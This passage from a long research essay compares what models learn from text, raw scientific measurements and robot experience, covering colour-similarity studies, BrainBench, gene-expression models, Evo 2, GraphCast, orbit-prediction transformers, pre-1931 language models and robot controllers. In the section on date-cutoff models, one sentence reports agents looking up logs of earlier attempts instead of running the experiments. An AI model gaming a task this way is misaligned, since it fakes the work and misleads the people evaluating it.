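The best layer of BERT reached a rank correlation of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, when one pair of colours was more alike than another on the map, BERT's representations agreed about 62% of the time. The smallest version of BERT reached only 0.08, so larger models captured more of the arrangement. An older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers did almost as well as the full BERT, at 0.23. Some of the structure of colour therefore seems easy to find from which words appear near each other.

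Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched the map less well, presumably because these phrases give little information about what anything looks like. Colour words that described many different things matched it better.

Marjieh and colleagues asked newer models directly. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of colours, sounds or tastes and asked how similar the two were, after showing three examples of people's ratings. These are the correlations with people's judgements for the best model in each case:

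| What the models compared | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The low figure for consonants partly reflects disagreement among people. When the researchers split the human participants in half, the two halves correlated at only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch.

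Numbers may partly explain the top three results. The researchers described colours with the codes that web designers use, in which FF0000 means full red with no green or blue. Anyone could estimate from these codes that two colours are close without knowing what colour is. Pitch and loudness also have numerical scales, but instruments such as the clarinet and oboe have only names. Numerical closeness can't explain why the models, like Western listeners, rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, because notes closer together have closer frequencies. A model could learn this similarity from writing about music.

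GPT-4 outperformed the average of the other two models on colour by about as much as it did on pitch and taste, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training on text rather than to training on images. When naming colours in Russian, GPT-4 also distinguished dark blue from light blue, as Russian speakers do, so it had learned categories that depend on language as well as vision.

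### Weaker agreement about the senses and movement

Similarity between two colours is a narrow test. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two collections, one by 829 people and the other by 3,500. Some ratings cover qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. Others cover how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each sense, or through moving a body part such as the hand or foot.

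The models' ratings matched people's most closely when they did not involve the senses or movement, less closely for the senses, and least closely for movement. Models also trained on images gave visual ratings closer to people's. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reached similar conclusions.

The benefit from images seems to conflict with Marjieh and colleagues' result for colour, but the tasks were different, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than whether it learned from pictures. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-4o's, a later model built to handle images and sound. All four models' ratings differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from one another.

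Even for abstract words, how closely models agree with people depends on how researchers ask. The models that Xu and colleagues tested agreed with people best when rating words on qualities that don't involve the senses or movement. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) instead had 21 models freely list properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between their answers and those of people, who often mention feelings, bodily states and social situations. The paper also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that corresponded to sensations, feelings and social life, so these models had learned something about those aspects of a concept, even if they did not mention them the way people do.

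### Why text can make green bananas look normal

Text can also mislead a reader about ordinary things, because people tend to leave out what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. A shopper who buys yellow bananas will probably write "bananas", but one who finds only unripe ones may write "green bananas".

Suppose that writers mention 1,000 bananas, of which 950 are yellow and 50 are green. They state the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones:

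yellow: 950 × 0.01 = 9.5 mentions

green: 50 × 0.40 = 20 mentions

A model that only counted these phrases would estimate that about two-thirds of bananas are green. A video of the same bananas would show that 95% are yellow, so raw recordings reflect the frequency of each color more accurately here.

What text omits has affected real models. In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi hid the colour word in Wikipedia sentences and tested whether language models could predict it. According to Abdou and colleagues, the models could do so to some extent but tended to over-generalise. Hauptman and colleagues describe more recent work by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, in which smaller models sometimes named an uncommon colour, such as green for a banana, a mistake blind people did not seem to make. GPT-4 gave the usual colours even for unfamiliar animals, such as brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls.

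Scale has therefore reduced the problem, at least for colour. A larger collection of text is more likely to include a children's book or an encyclopedia that states the obvious, and a larger model can retain more of these statements. It may also learn to infer what writers leave out. For example, "The bananas were still green" implies that they will soon change colour.

Scale helps much less with facts that people rarely have a reason to write down, such as how far a sleeve rides up when someone reaches for a shelf.

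### Text that prepares a model to see

Training on text can also help a language model use pictures later. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of text help. They pretrained 16 language models of three billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law, food or general web pages. They then connected each model to an existing image encoder, trained it on captions and questions about pictures, and gave it 16 visual tests.

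The models that did best on tests of counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles had learned from code, mathematics and academic writing, or from text about art and food, which is full of visual description. The researchers then varied the share of training text from each category. Visual results kept improving as the share of text involving reasoning rose to about 75%. A small amount of text about the visible world was important, but adding more soon stopped helping.

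This is surprising if text helps with vision by describing what people see. Code describes few scenes, and Han and colleagues suggest that it teaches general skills in logic and composition that also work on pictures. The pattern held for reasoning tasks with three image encoders, including two that had learned from pictures without captions, so it probably doesn't depend on knowledge the encoder got from captions.

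Some of the differences were small. In a finer search over mixtures that were all at least half reasoning text, average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the researchers used one random seed throughout. Han and colleagues also found that models can answer some questions about pictures from language alone. Better reasoning may therefore have improved the models' guesses as well as their use of the image.

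Recognising what is in a picture depended less on the kind of text. General web pages prepared models best for this task, especially when the object was small, perhaps because they mention so many different things. But results differed between image encoders, and removing perception questions from the training data did the most harm to general recognition and to reading text and charts. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that text brings a similar benefit when a model learns from text and images together.

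### Which knowledge gets through

Text seems to convey relations and reasons best. Readers can learn which animals belong together, which colours are alike and why a manual has fewer colours than a storybook, even if they have never seen any of these things. Text also conveys emotional meaning well when researchers ask for ratings.

Text is less reliable for details that cannot be inferred from other facts. Blind people often do not know the colour of a particular animal or the relative size of a bear and a cow. A large model can memorise many such facts if somebody has stated them, so information about colour is often in the text but too scattered for a person to collect. Taste and timbre seem harder to learn from text, because the names of flavours and instruments convey little about how they compare.

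In these studies, language conveys movement least well, and motor skill may need practice that no description can replace. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people made relatively fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but not for objects they could pick up. They had learned about those objects by touch and did not need to rely on other people's descriptions.

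Knowing facts about how something looks is also different from being able to recognize it. A language model may have learned from text that axolotls are pink, but it can't pick one out in a photograph until someone gives it an image encoder and trains it to use the encoder's output.

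## Scientific papers versus raw measurements as training data

Researchers often produce both raw measurements and text about the same thing. For example, they may switch off a gene, measure how active thousands of other genes become, and then write a paper explaining what happened and why. A model can learn from the measurements or from the paper, so science is a good place to compare the three views.

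If text contains the results of human thinking, models trained on scientific papers should outperform those trained on raw measurements, because researchers have already decided which readings matter. If text is one kind of data among many, models trained on measurements should catch up as datasets and computing power grow. Those who think text leaves out too much expect papers to help mainly with what people have already worked out. They think a learner must get what nobody has written down from measurements, preferably in experiments it chooses itself.

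### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested how well models can predict a finding they have not read. Their test, BrainBench, used abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. The researchers wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, such as activity in a brain region increasing when it had really decreased. Neuroscientists had to pick the real version. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as a language model's choice.

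The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. Counting only answers from neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on an item raised the human score to 66.2%. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as far larger ones, and further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers improved one of them by about 3%.

Memorization doesn't seem to explain the result. Abstracts from early 2023 were more likely to have already appeared online as preprints, but the models did no better on them than on later ones. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test items, also beat the experts.

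The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that contained the result, so they were using the background and methods. They may have learned what such methods usually find. But authors write the background after they know the result, and may hint at it without meaning to. The neuroscientists read the same hints, but may have been worse at using them.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed scientific text did as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. Reversing a text makes its argument hard to follow but keeps related words near each other. This suggests that the models benefited less from the papers' explanations than from their selection and labelling, which put the name of a brain region near the name of a method and a word such as "impaired". Luo and colleagues likewise suspect that predicting neuroscience results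 depends on many noisy signals and is unlike deduction.

In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects of treatments in 70 social science survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. For unpublished studies, the correlation was 0.90.

These results favour papers, but both tests give the model an experiment that someone already considered worth doing. BrainBench also offers only two possible answers.

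### Genes in papers and genes in cells

Biologists can measure which genes are active in a single cell, and public collections hold tens of millions of such measurements. Two models trained on them, Geneformer and scGPT, learned to predict hidden readings much as a language model predicts words.

GenePT, by Yiqun Chen and James Zou, skips this training. As *Small, open-source text-embedding models as substitutes to OpenAI models for gene analysis* explains, it takes the standard description of each gene from a US government database and uses an OpenAI model to turn the description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To represent a cell, one version of GenePT averages the embeddings of its genes, giving active genes more weight:

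cell = Σ (activity of gene g × embedding of g) / Σ (activity of gene g)

GenePT represents a cell as the average of its genes' embeddings, weighted by how active each gene is. Chen and Zou reported that GenePT matched or beat Geneformer and scGPT on many tasks, including classifying genes and sorting cells by type, although it was not trained on cell measurements.

A harder task is predicting how switching off one gene affects the others. *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* tested the same simple prediction program with different descriptions of the genes, some from scGPT and others from scELMO, which, like GenePT, makes embeddings from text. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured changes.

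| Dataset | Embeddings from cell measurements (scGPT) | Embeddings from text (scELMO) |
|---|---|---|
| Adamson | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| Norman | 0.583 | 0.663 |
| Replogle, K562 cells | 0.421 | 0.471 |
| Replogle, RPE1 cells | 0.635 | 0.651 |

Text did better on three of the four datasets, mostly by a small margin. Labels from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue in which curators record what each gene does, worked about as well as text. scGPT did worse when the researchers trained it further and used it to make the predictions directly, so it had learned more about genes than its own predictions reflected.

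A gene's description may summarise earlier experiments that switched the gene off. This is the advantage expected under the first view, but it disappears for a gene nobody has studied.

Models trained on measurements of cells have also struggled to beat much simpler methods. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep learning models, five of them pretrained on large collections of cells, with deliberately crude rules. None of the models beat the rules. One rule predicts the effect of altering two genes by adding the effects of altering each one separately. If altering one gene lowers a reading by 2 units and altering the other lowers it by 1, the rule predicts a fall of 3. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*,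 Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reached a similar conclusion at Pfizer.

*Systema* helps explain why crude rules do so well. Across ten datasets, predicting the average of all altered cells did about as well as established models. Many alterations put cells under similar stress, so much of the response is the same whichever gene the experimenter chose. A prediction can therefore score well without containing anything specific to that gene, which makes the tests less informative about both the deep models and GenePT.

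Newer results are more mixed. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, cites several benchmarks where pretrained models do better by other measures of success, and concludes that "the jury is still out". In July 2026, however, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported another simple method that matched deep models on four datasets.

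Models trained on raw measurements have also produced findings that were in no paper. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's developer describes using the model to identify a previously unknown regulator of genes in heart muscle cells and possible treatment targets for a heart disease. Experiments in cells then supported both findings. A few confirmed predictions show that such a model can find something new, but they don't show how often it is wrong.

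The kind of measurement may matter more than the amount. Most of the tens of millions of cells in these collections were observed without being altered. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that learned from experiments that did alter cells. The model predicted the results of new experiments better than GenePT, Geneformer or scGPT did. This fits Silver and Sutton's view that a learner needs to see the consequences of actions, although here other people chose the actions.

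### Genomes and the weather

Cell measurements are noisy, and 30 million cells may be too few. DNA is a fairer test of whether measurements can catch up, because it is plentiful and consists of discrete symbols, as text does, even though humans did not write it. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has up to 40 billion parameters and learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, close to the ten trillion tokens of text that Dubois estimates are available for language models.

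Evo 2 can judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful without having seen any examples labelled harmful or harmless. It compares how probable the DNA is with and without the change:

score = log P(sequence with the mutation) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means the mutated sequence looks unlike the DNA of living things. The method worked well on mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Brian Hie's group, which helped develop Evo 2, has also used such models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses.

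So a model can learn a wide range of abilities within biology from data that contain no human thought. This supports the view that text is one kind of data among many. But Evo 2's training data, unlike raw camera footage, had already been filtered. Natural selection had removed most of the fatal mistakes, because an organism with a fatal mutation rarely leaves descendants for anyone to sequence. This process keeps what works without producing an explanation, as happened when the students passed on the settings of their fastest wheels.

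Weather forecasting seems to be an even clearer success for measurements. GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather data and makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 accuracy measures.

However, GraphCast did not learn from instrument readings. Its data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by repeatedly correcting a physics simulation with observations. In its simplest form, the correction is:

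estimate = simulation + K × (observation − simulation)

K = (simulation error)² / [(simulation error)² + (observation error)²]

If the simulation gives 12 degrees with a typical error of 1, and a thermometer gives 15 with a typical error of 0.5, K is 0.8 and the estimate is 14.4 degrees. Over ocean with no observations nearby, the estimate is the simulation's value.

GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points, four times a day, or about 940 million numbers a day. ERA5, its training data, used about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and about 24 million by 2019. Even at the later rate, GraphCast was trained on about 40 numbers for every observation. Equations that people had discovered supplied the rest, so the data are heavily processed, though with physics instead of words.

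ECMWF has since tested whether this processing is necessary. Its experimental GraphDOP system, described in 2024, learned only from observations, such as satellite and weather-station readings, and made useful forecasts up to five days ahead. A model can therefore learn a fair amount about the weather without the processing, though the processing evidently helps a great deal, since GraphCast's forecasts are useful twice as far ahead.

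Learning to forecast is also different from learning the laws behind the weather. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong hurricanes from a weather model's training data and found that it could no longer forecast them and instead underestimated their strength. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, so it had transferred what it learned from other oceans.

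### An orbit model that didn't find Newton's law

Nobody knows exactly what a perfect weather model should have learned, but for planets the answer is known. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to tides and falling apples:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton.

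They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. It became very good at predicting positions, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

A model might use Newton's law without being able to state it, so the researchers looked at how it learned a related task. They trained it a little further on the forces acting on some planets and had it predict the rest. Somebody who understood gravity would need very few examples. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the model's predicted forces in five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

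F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't involve distance at all, and neither did two of the others. When the researchers gave a much simpler predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The researchers gave the model two correct forces from each solar system in the test, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. The orbits alone would not have been enough, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit.

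The experiment shows that extremely accurate prediction doesn't require an explanation. A model needs only the shape of an ellipse to continue it, just as the video generators trained on moving shapes could predict familiar motion without learning a physical law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, further explained why the model failed. It represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training, its representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. When the researchers used continuous coordinates and gave a model the last 100 positions, it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. When they gave it only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly instead.

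The reason is that two points are too few to determine an ellipse. The model has to work out how the planet's motion is changing:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. So a transformer can find something like Newton's law in raw measurements, which weakens the pessimistic reading of the first experiment. But the researchers knew two positions were the right number because they knew Newton's law. They also gave every sun the same mass. In the earlier data the masses varied, so two positions would not have been enough to work out the force. The model that learned Kepler's ellipses also made better predictions, so anyone who chose between the two models by accuracy would have discarded the Newtonian one.

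Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on orbits. Physics textbooks state the law of gravitation, so the models' training data must have included it many times. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and a number for ten of those positions, and had to predict the remaining numbers. The numbers were forces, but the prompt didn't label them. Most of the answers were poor. In this small test of models from 2025, training on the law was not enough for the models to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

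### Cell measurements written as sentences

Some researchers combine the two kinds of data. GeneCompass adds existing biological knowledge about genes to measurements from tens of millions of cells. Cell2Sentence, from David van Dijk's laboratory at Yale, turns each cell's measurements into text by listing the names of its genes from most to least active. A cell might become "MALAT1 B2M TMSB4X ACTB", followed by hundreds of other names. The exact amounts are lost, but a program can estimate them from the order, since activity falls fairly regularly down the list.

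The advantage is that an ordinary language model can read these sentences. Many of the gene names already appeared in papers it was trained on, so each of those names connects the measurement to what people have written about the gene. In 2025, Yale and Google developed C2S-Scale, training language models of up to 27 billion parameters on data from more than 50 million cells together with biological text.

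The researchers used the largest model to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model identified silmitasertib, which had no previously known link to this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug did little alone, but combined with a low dose of the signal it increased the markers that make cells visible to the immune system by about 50%.

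This result fits the idea that papers and measurements supply different things. Papers had described the drug but not the conditional effect. However, a single success doesn't show how many of the model's other suggestions would fail. To find out what the text contributed, researchers could replace the gene names with meaningless codes and retrain the model.

### Models that stop at a date

Another way to test what papers can teach is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested ending the training data at 1911 and checking whether the model arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge isn't enough because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, that knowledge still affects its answers.

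The early results are mostly failures. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang [张], 2026), a newspaper account of reporting by *Nature*, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. When Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it, and most of its answers merely sounded like physics of the time.

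Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a model of the same design on modern web pages. The pre-1931 model did about as well as the modern one on tasks involving language and numbers, but did worse on tests of knowledge, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930. Given a few examples of computer programs, which did not exist in its training data, it could write some very simple ones. In one case, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

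These models are weak for reasons unrelated to the limits of text. The books and newspapers they are trained on come from scans full of errors. In a controlled comparison, Nick Levine and colleagues found that training on scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on the same text transcribed by people, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A modern model of this quality probably would not produce a new theory of gravity either, so their failures are little evidence yet about what text from 1911 contains.

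Successes would need careful checking too. Talkie knows that Franklin Roosevelt became president and that Germany was divided after the Second World War, because some later text got through the filters. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on 2,344 dated events and found that they generally stayed within their cutoffs, but acknowledges that the test can't rule out leaks. Tests in invented worlds have a similar problem. When ARIA (2026), a British research agency, had agents work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds, some looked for the logs of earlier attempts instead of doing the experiments.

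Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks better models of this kind would still fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes abduction, which is inventing a new explanation, from deducing consequences from premises and generalising from many cases. He argues that Einstein had too little data to generalise from and so must have jumped from imagined experience to new premises. Zahavy therefore proposes giving models a simulated physical world in which to imagine things.

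The distinction is useful, but the conclusion is too strong. Much of what Einstein used was in print by 1911, including Mercury's slight deviation from its predicted orbit and the puzzling fact that objects of different mass fall at the same rate. A language model might also be able to invent an explanation, since systems that began with text have since proved mathematical results that no person had. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, regards AI's refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as real conceptual progress, though one that combined ideas already in the literature.

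Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied smaller discoveries, which are easier to count. Their theory concerns facts that occur exactly once in the training data, which they call monofacts. If 200 of 1,000 recorded statements occur only once, a standard estimate gives the next statement a 20% chance of being new. A model that reflects its data accurately should therefore spend about 20% of its output on statements it has not seen. Some of these will be discoveries and the rest will be false. Leaving out small terms for sampling error, the limits are:

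α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − c) ≤ share of output that is discoveries ≤ β × (μ + c)

μ is the share of monofacts, and c is how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a plausible new statement is true, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that are not even plausible. With μ = 0.2, c = 0, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, discoveries would make up between 1% and 10% of the output.

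To test this, they trained models on datasets with different shares of monofacts, then asked the models for formulas of chemicals with given properties and for changes to DNA that would alter a gene's activity. The correct answers had appeared after the models' original training data ended. Models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries, and the variety of the training data did not explain the difference. If the same is true of papers, a thousand reports of different findings would better prepare a model to make discoveries than a thousand reports of the same finding.

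### What papers leave out

Scientists return to the same subjects. A 2017 analysis in *Nature* found that 100 of the about 20,000 human genes that code for proteins account for more than a quarter of the papers that the US National Library of Medicine has tagged by gene. A method such as GenePT has little text to draw on for most of the other genes, while an instrument that measures gene activity measures them all in the same way.

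Papers also report successes more often than failures. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published trials of antidepressants with the records drug companies had to give the US regulator.

| | Trials | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the regulator | 74 | 38 | 51% |
| According to the journals | 51 | 48 | 94% |

Journals had published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 36 other trials, they never published 22, published 11 in a form that made them look positive, and published only three accurately. A model trained on the journals would predict that these drugs nearly always beat a placebo, just as a model that counts phrases may predict that most bananas are green. Reading more text could reveal the usual colour of bananas, but reading more of the same journals would not reveal how often the drugs beat a placebo.

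BrainBench has the same limitation, because all its correct answers came from published abstracts. It measures how well a model predicts what neuroscientists publish, which differs from what happens in their laboratories to the extent that they don't publish failed experiments.

Even an honest and thorough paper omits techniques its authors don't know they use. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone; they all needed contact with someone who had already built one. More recently, two American laboratories could not get matching results from the same breast tissue until their scientists worked side by side. They noticed that one group stirred the samples vigorously while the other rocked them gently, a difference that a video of the bench would have shown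 at once.

Some of what papers leave out can be recovered. Paul Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) collected failed reactions from old laboratory notebooks at Haverford College and trained a model on both failures and successes. Its recommendations for making new crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists' recommendations. The notebooks were also text, so the result supports writing more down and isn't evidence against learning from text.

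A later study from the same group fits less well with the view that human selection improves data. Xiwen Jia and colleagues (2019) found that chemists kept choosing the same ingredients: 17% of the available amine compounds appeared in 79% of the reported crystals. The researchers then ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen conditions and found that the popular choices were no more likely to succeed. A model trained on a small set of random experiments predicted new reactions better than one trained on a larger set that people had chosen.

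## What each view implies for robots

A robot can run its own experiments, such as pushing a glass to see whether the glass slides or tips over. The three views differ on how much of a robot's skill will come from such experiments and how much from existing data.

If text contains the results of human thinking, robots should gain most from knowledge that people have put into words. Text should help a robot recognise an unfamiliar object and work out what to do with it, but not judge how hard to grip it. If text is one kind of data among many, developers should be able to scale up robot recordings and video as they scaled up text. Controllers built on video models should also eventually match those built on language models. If learning must start from experience, neither text nor footage of other people will be enough, and robots will gain most by acting and seeing what happens.

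### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot controller built on a model that has already learned from text and pictures. Google announced an early example, RT-2, in July 2023. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. RT-2 output its movements as tokens, as a language model outputs words.

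Physical Intelligence's models have a separate part for movement, called the "action expert." The core is Gemma, an open language model from Google, with a vision encoder for images. In what he called a fanciful comparison to the brain, Levine told Patel that the vision encoder is like the visual cortex and the action expert is like the motor cortex. When told to clean up the kitchen, the model processes the camera images and may first write an intermediate step, such as picking up a dish. This written step works like a chain of thought. The action expert then turns the language model's internal activity into continuous movements.

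In π0.7, which the company described in April 2026, the language and vision part has four billion parameters and the action expert has 860 million. The action expert plans 50 movements at a time, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new plan.

The action expert has to choose precise numbers, and often several different movements would work. If some people in the recordings reached round a glass on the left and others on the right, a model that predicted the average would knock the glass over. *π0.5* (2025), which describes an earlier model, avoids this with flow matching, a method that gradually turns random noise into one possible movement. During training, a program mixes a real movement a with noise ω:

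mixture = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

τ runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the real movement). The action expert receives the mixture and learns to predict ω − a. To act, it starts from noise and takes ten small steps in the opposite direction. Suppose the noise for one joint is 10 degrees and the right movement is 30. A perfect prediction is −20, so each step adds 2 degrees.

### What robots gain from text

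Brianna Zitkovich and colleagues found that their controller, RT-2, succeeded about twice as often as earlier controllers with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. Learning from the web let the robot use the movements in its recordings in new situations, but did not teach it new movements.

Later experiments show a similar pattern. *π0.5* describes a test in which the company left out web data, mainly captioned pictures and questions about pictures. In mock homes it had never seen, the robot put away dishes and laundry and made beds about as well without this data, but it was worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from its robot recordings. Leaving out recordings from other robots reduced performance on the household tasks far more. However, even the version without web data started from a model that had learned from text and pictures, so the experiment measured only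 the benefit of adding more text and pictures.

Two studies used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, to test how much language matters. *TurboVLA* (2026) replaced each instruction with an arbitrary code for the task, and average success fell only from 97.6% to 96.6%. *CoT-WAM* (2026) describes a controller that includes a vision-language model, which processes both text and images. Replacing that model with fixed numerical summaries of the instructions lowered success by 1 percentage point on LIBERO, but by almost 10 on LIBERO-Plus, a version that varies conditions such as lighting, camera angle and wording. The vision-language model also processes the scene, so the larger loss isn't due to language alone.

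A controller can evidently do well on familiar tasks without using the meaning of its instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which introduced the harder version, controllers nearly always carried out the original task when researchers named a different target but left the scene unchanged. For example, one picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

Newer models follow instructions better. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) asked robots to do the reverse of what their recordings showed, such as putting dishes in the bin and rubbish in the dish tub. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. But when the recordings only showed food being moved from a fridge to a microwave, π0.7 also needed generated pictures of what each step should achieve to move it back.

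Text seems to help least with force, contact and timing. "Close the lid" does not specify how hard to press or when to let go. π0.7's only measurements are camera images and joint positions, so it has no direct reading of touch either. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, cites the argument that a VLA learns about objects from pictures and text but learns physics only from robot actions. General knowledge from captions is also evidently not the best preparation for control. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) replaced the language and vision part of the model with a version that had received further pretraining for robot control, and scores rose by 7.6 to 21.4 points with everything else unchanged.

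### Controllers built on video models

In 2026, many researchers instead built controllers on video generators. These controllers, called world-action models, take a camera image and an instruction and learn to predict both the coming frames and the movements that go with them. They usually produce a movement directly, whereas V-JEPA 2 compares the predicted results of many possible movements. *ZimaBlue* (2026) argues for them on the grounds that VLAs may identify what to do but often lack an explicit model of how a scene changes when the robot acts.

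Neither approach is clearly ahead on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the best score in the table for a video-based controller, while *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports the lowest.

| Controller | Built on | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| ΔWAM | video model | 87.8% |
| π0.5 | vision-language model | 85.7% |
| VLAct, from *Beyond Data Scaling* | vision-language model | 82.6% |
| Faster-WAM | video model | 78.3% |

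The two video-based controllers are 9.5 points apart, but the best of each kind differ by only 2.1. ΔWAM got its result without the large-scale pretraining on robot data that several of its rivals had, which counts in favour of video. But the video-based controllers don't share an obvious set of strengths. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes one that coped well with moved cameras and noisy images but was weak when the robot started in a different position. ΔWAM made some of its clearest gains when the starting position changed.

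Other comparisons conflict. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the video-based DreamZero, which learned from about 500 hours of robot recordings, made more than twice as much progress on unfamiliar tasks as VLAs did. But on a recent test called RoboDojo, VLAct beat every controller that its developers had designated a world-action model. VLAct completed only 7.6% of the tasks, so the test mostly shows that all these controllers still perform poorly.

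Combining the two approaches may work better than either alone. *World Pilot* (2026) added predictions from a world-action model to a VLA and tested the result on a real robot arm. One task was to fit a lid on a container, which requires precise alignment. When the researchers changed the container or its position, World Pilot succeeded in 13 or 14 of 20 attempts. The other controllers, including π0.5 and the video-based Cosmos Policy, succeeded in at most 6. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) also found that learning to predict the future generally helped controllers built on standard vision-language models.

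Video-based controllers may also focus better on the right object. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that they often disturbed irrelevant objects less than VLAs did, though it could not show that predicting the future was the reason. The controllers still receive written instructions, so none of these results shows what video could do without text.

### Scaling up recordings of robots and people

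More varied robot data helps. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot recordings from between 3 and 104 locations, using the same number of unique training samples for each. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model performed about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

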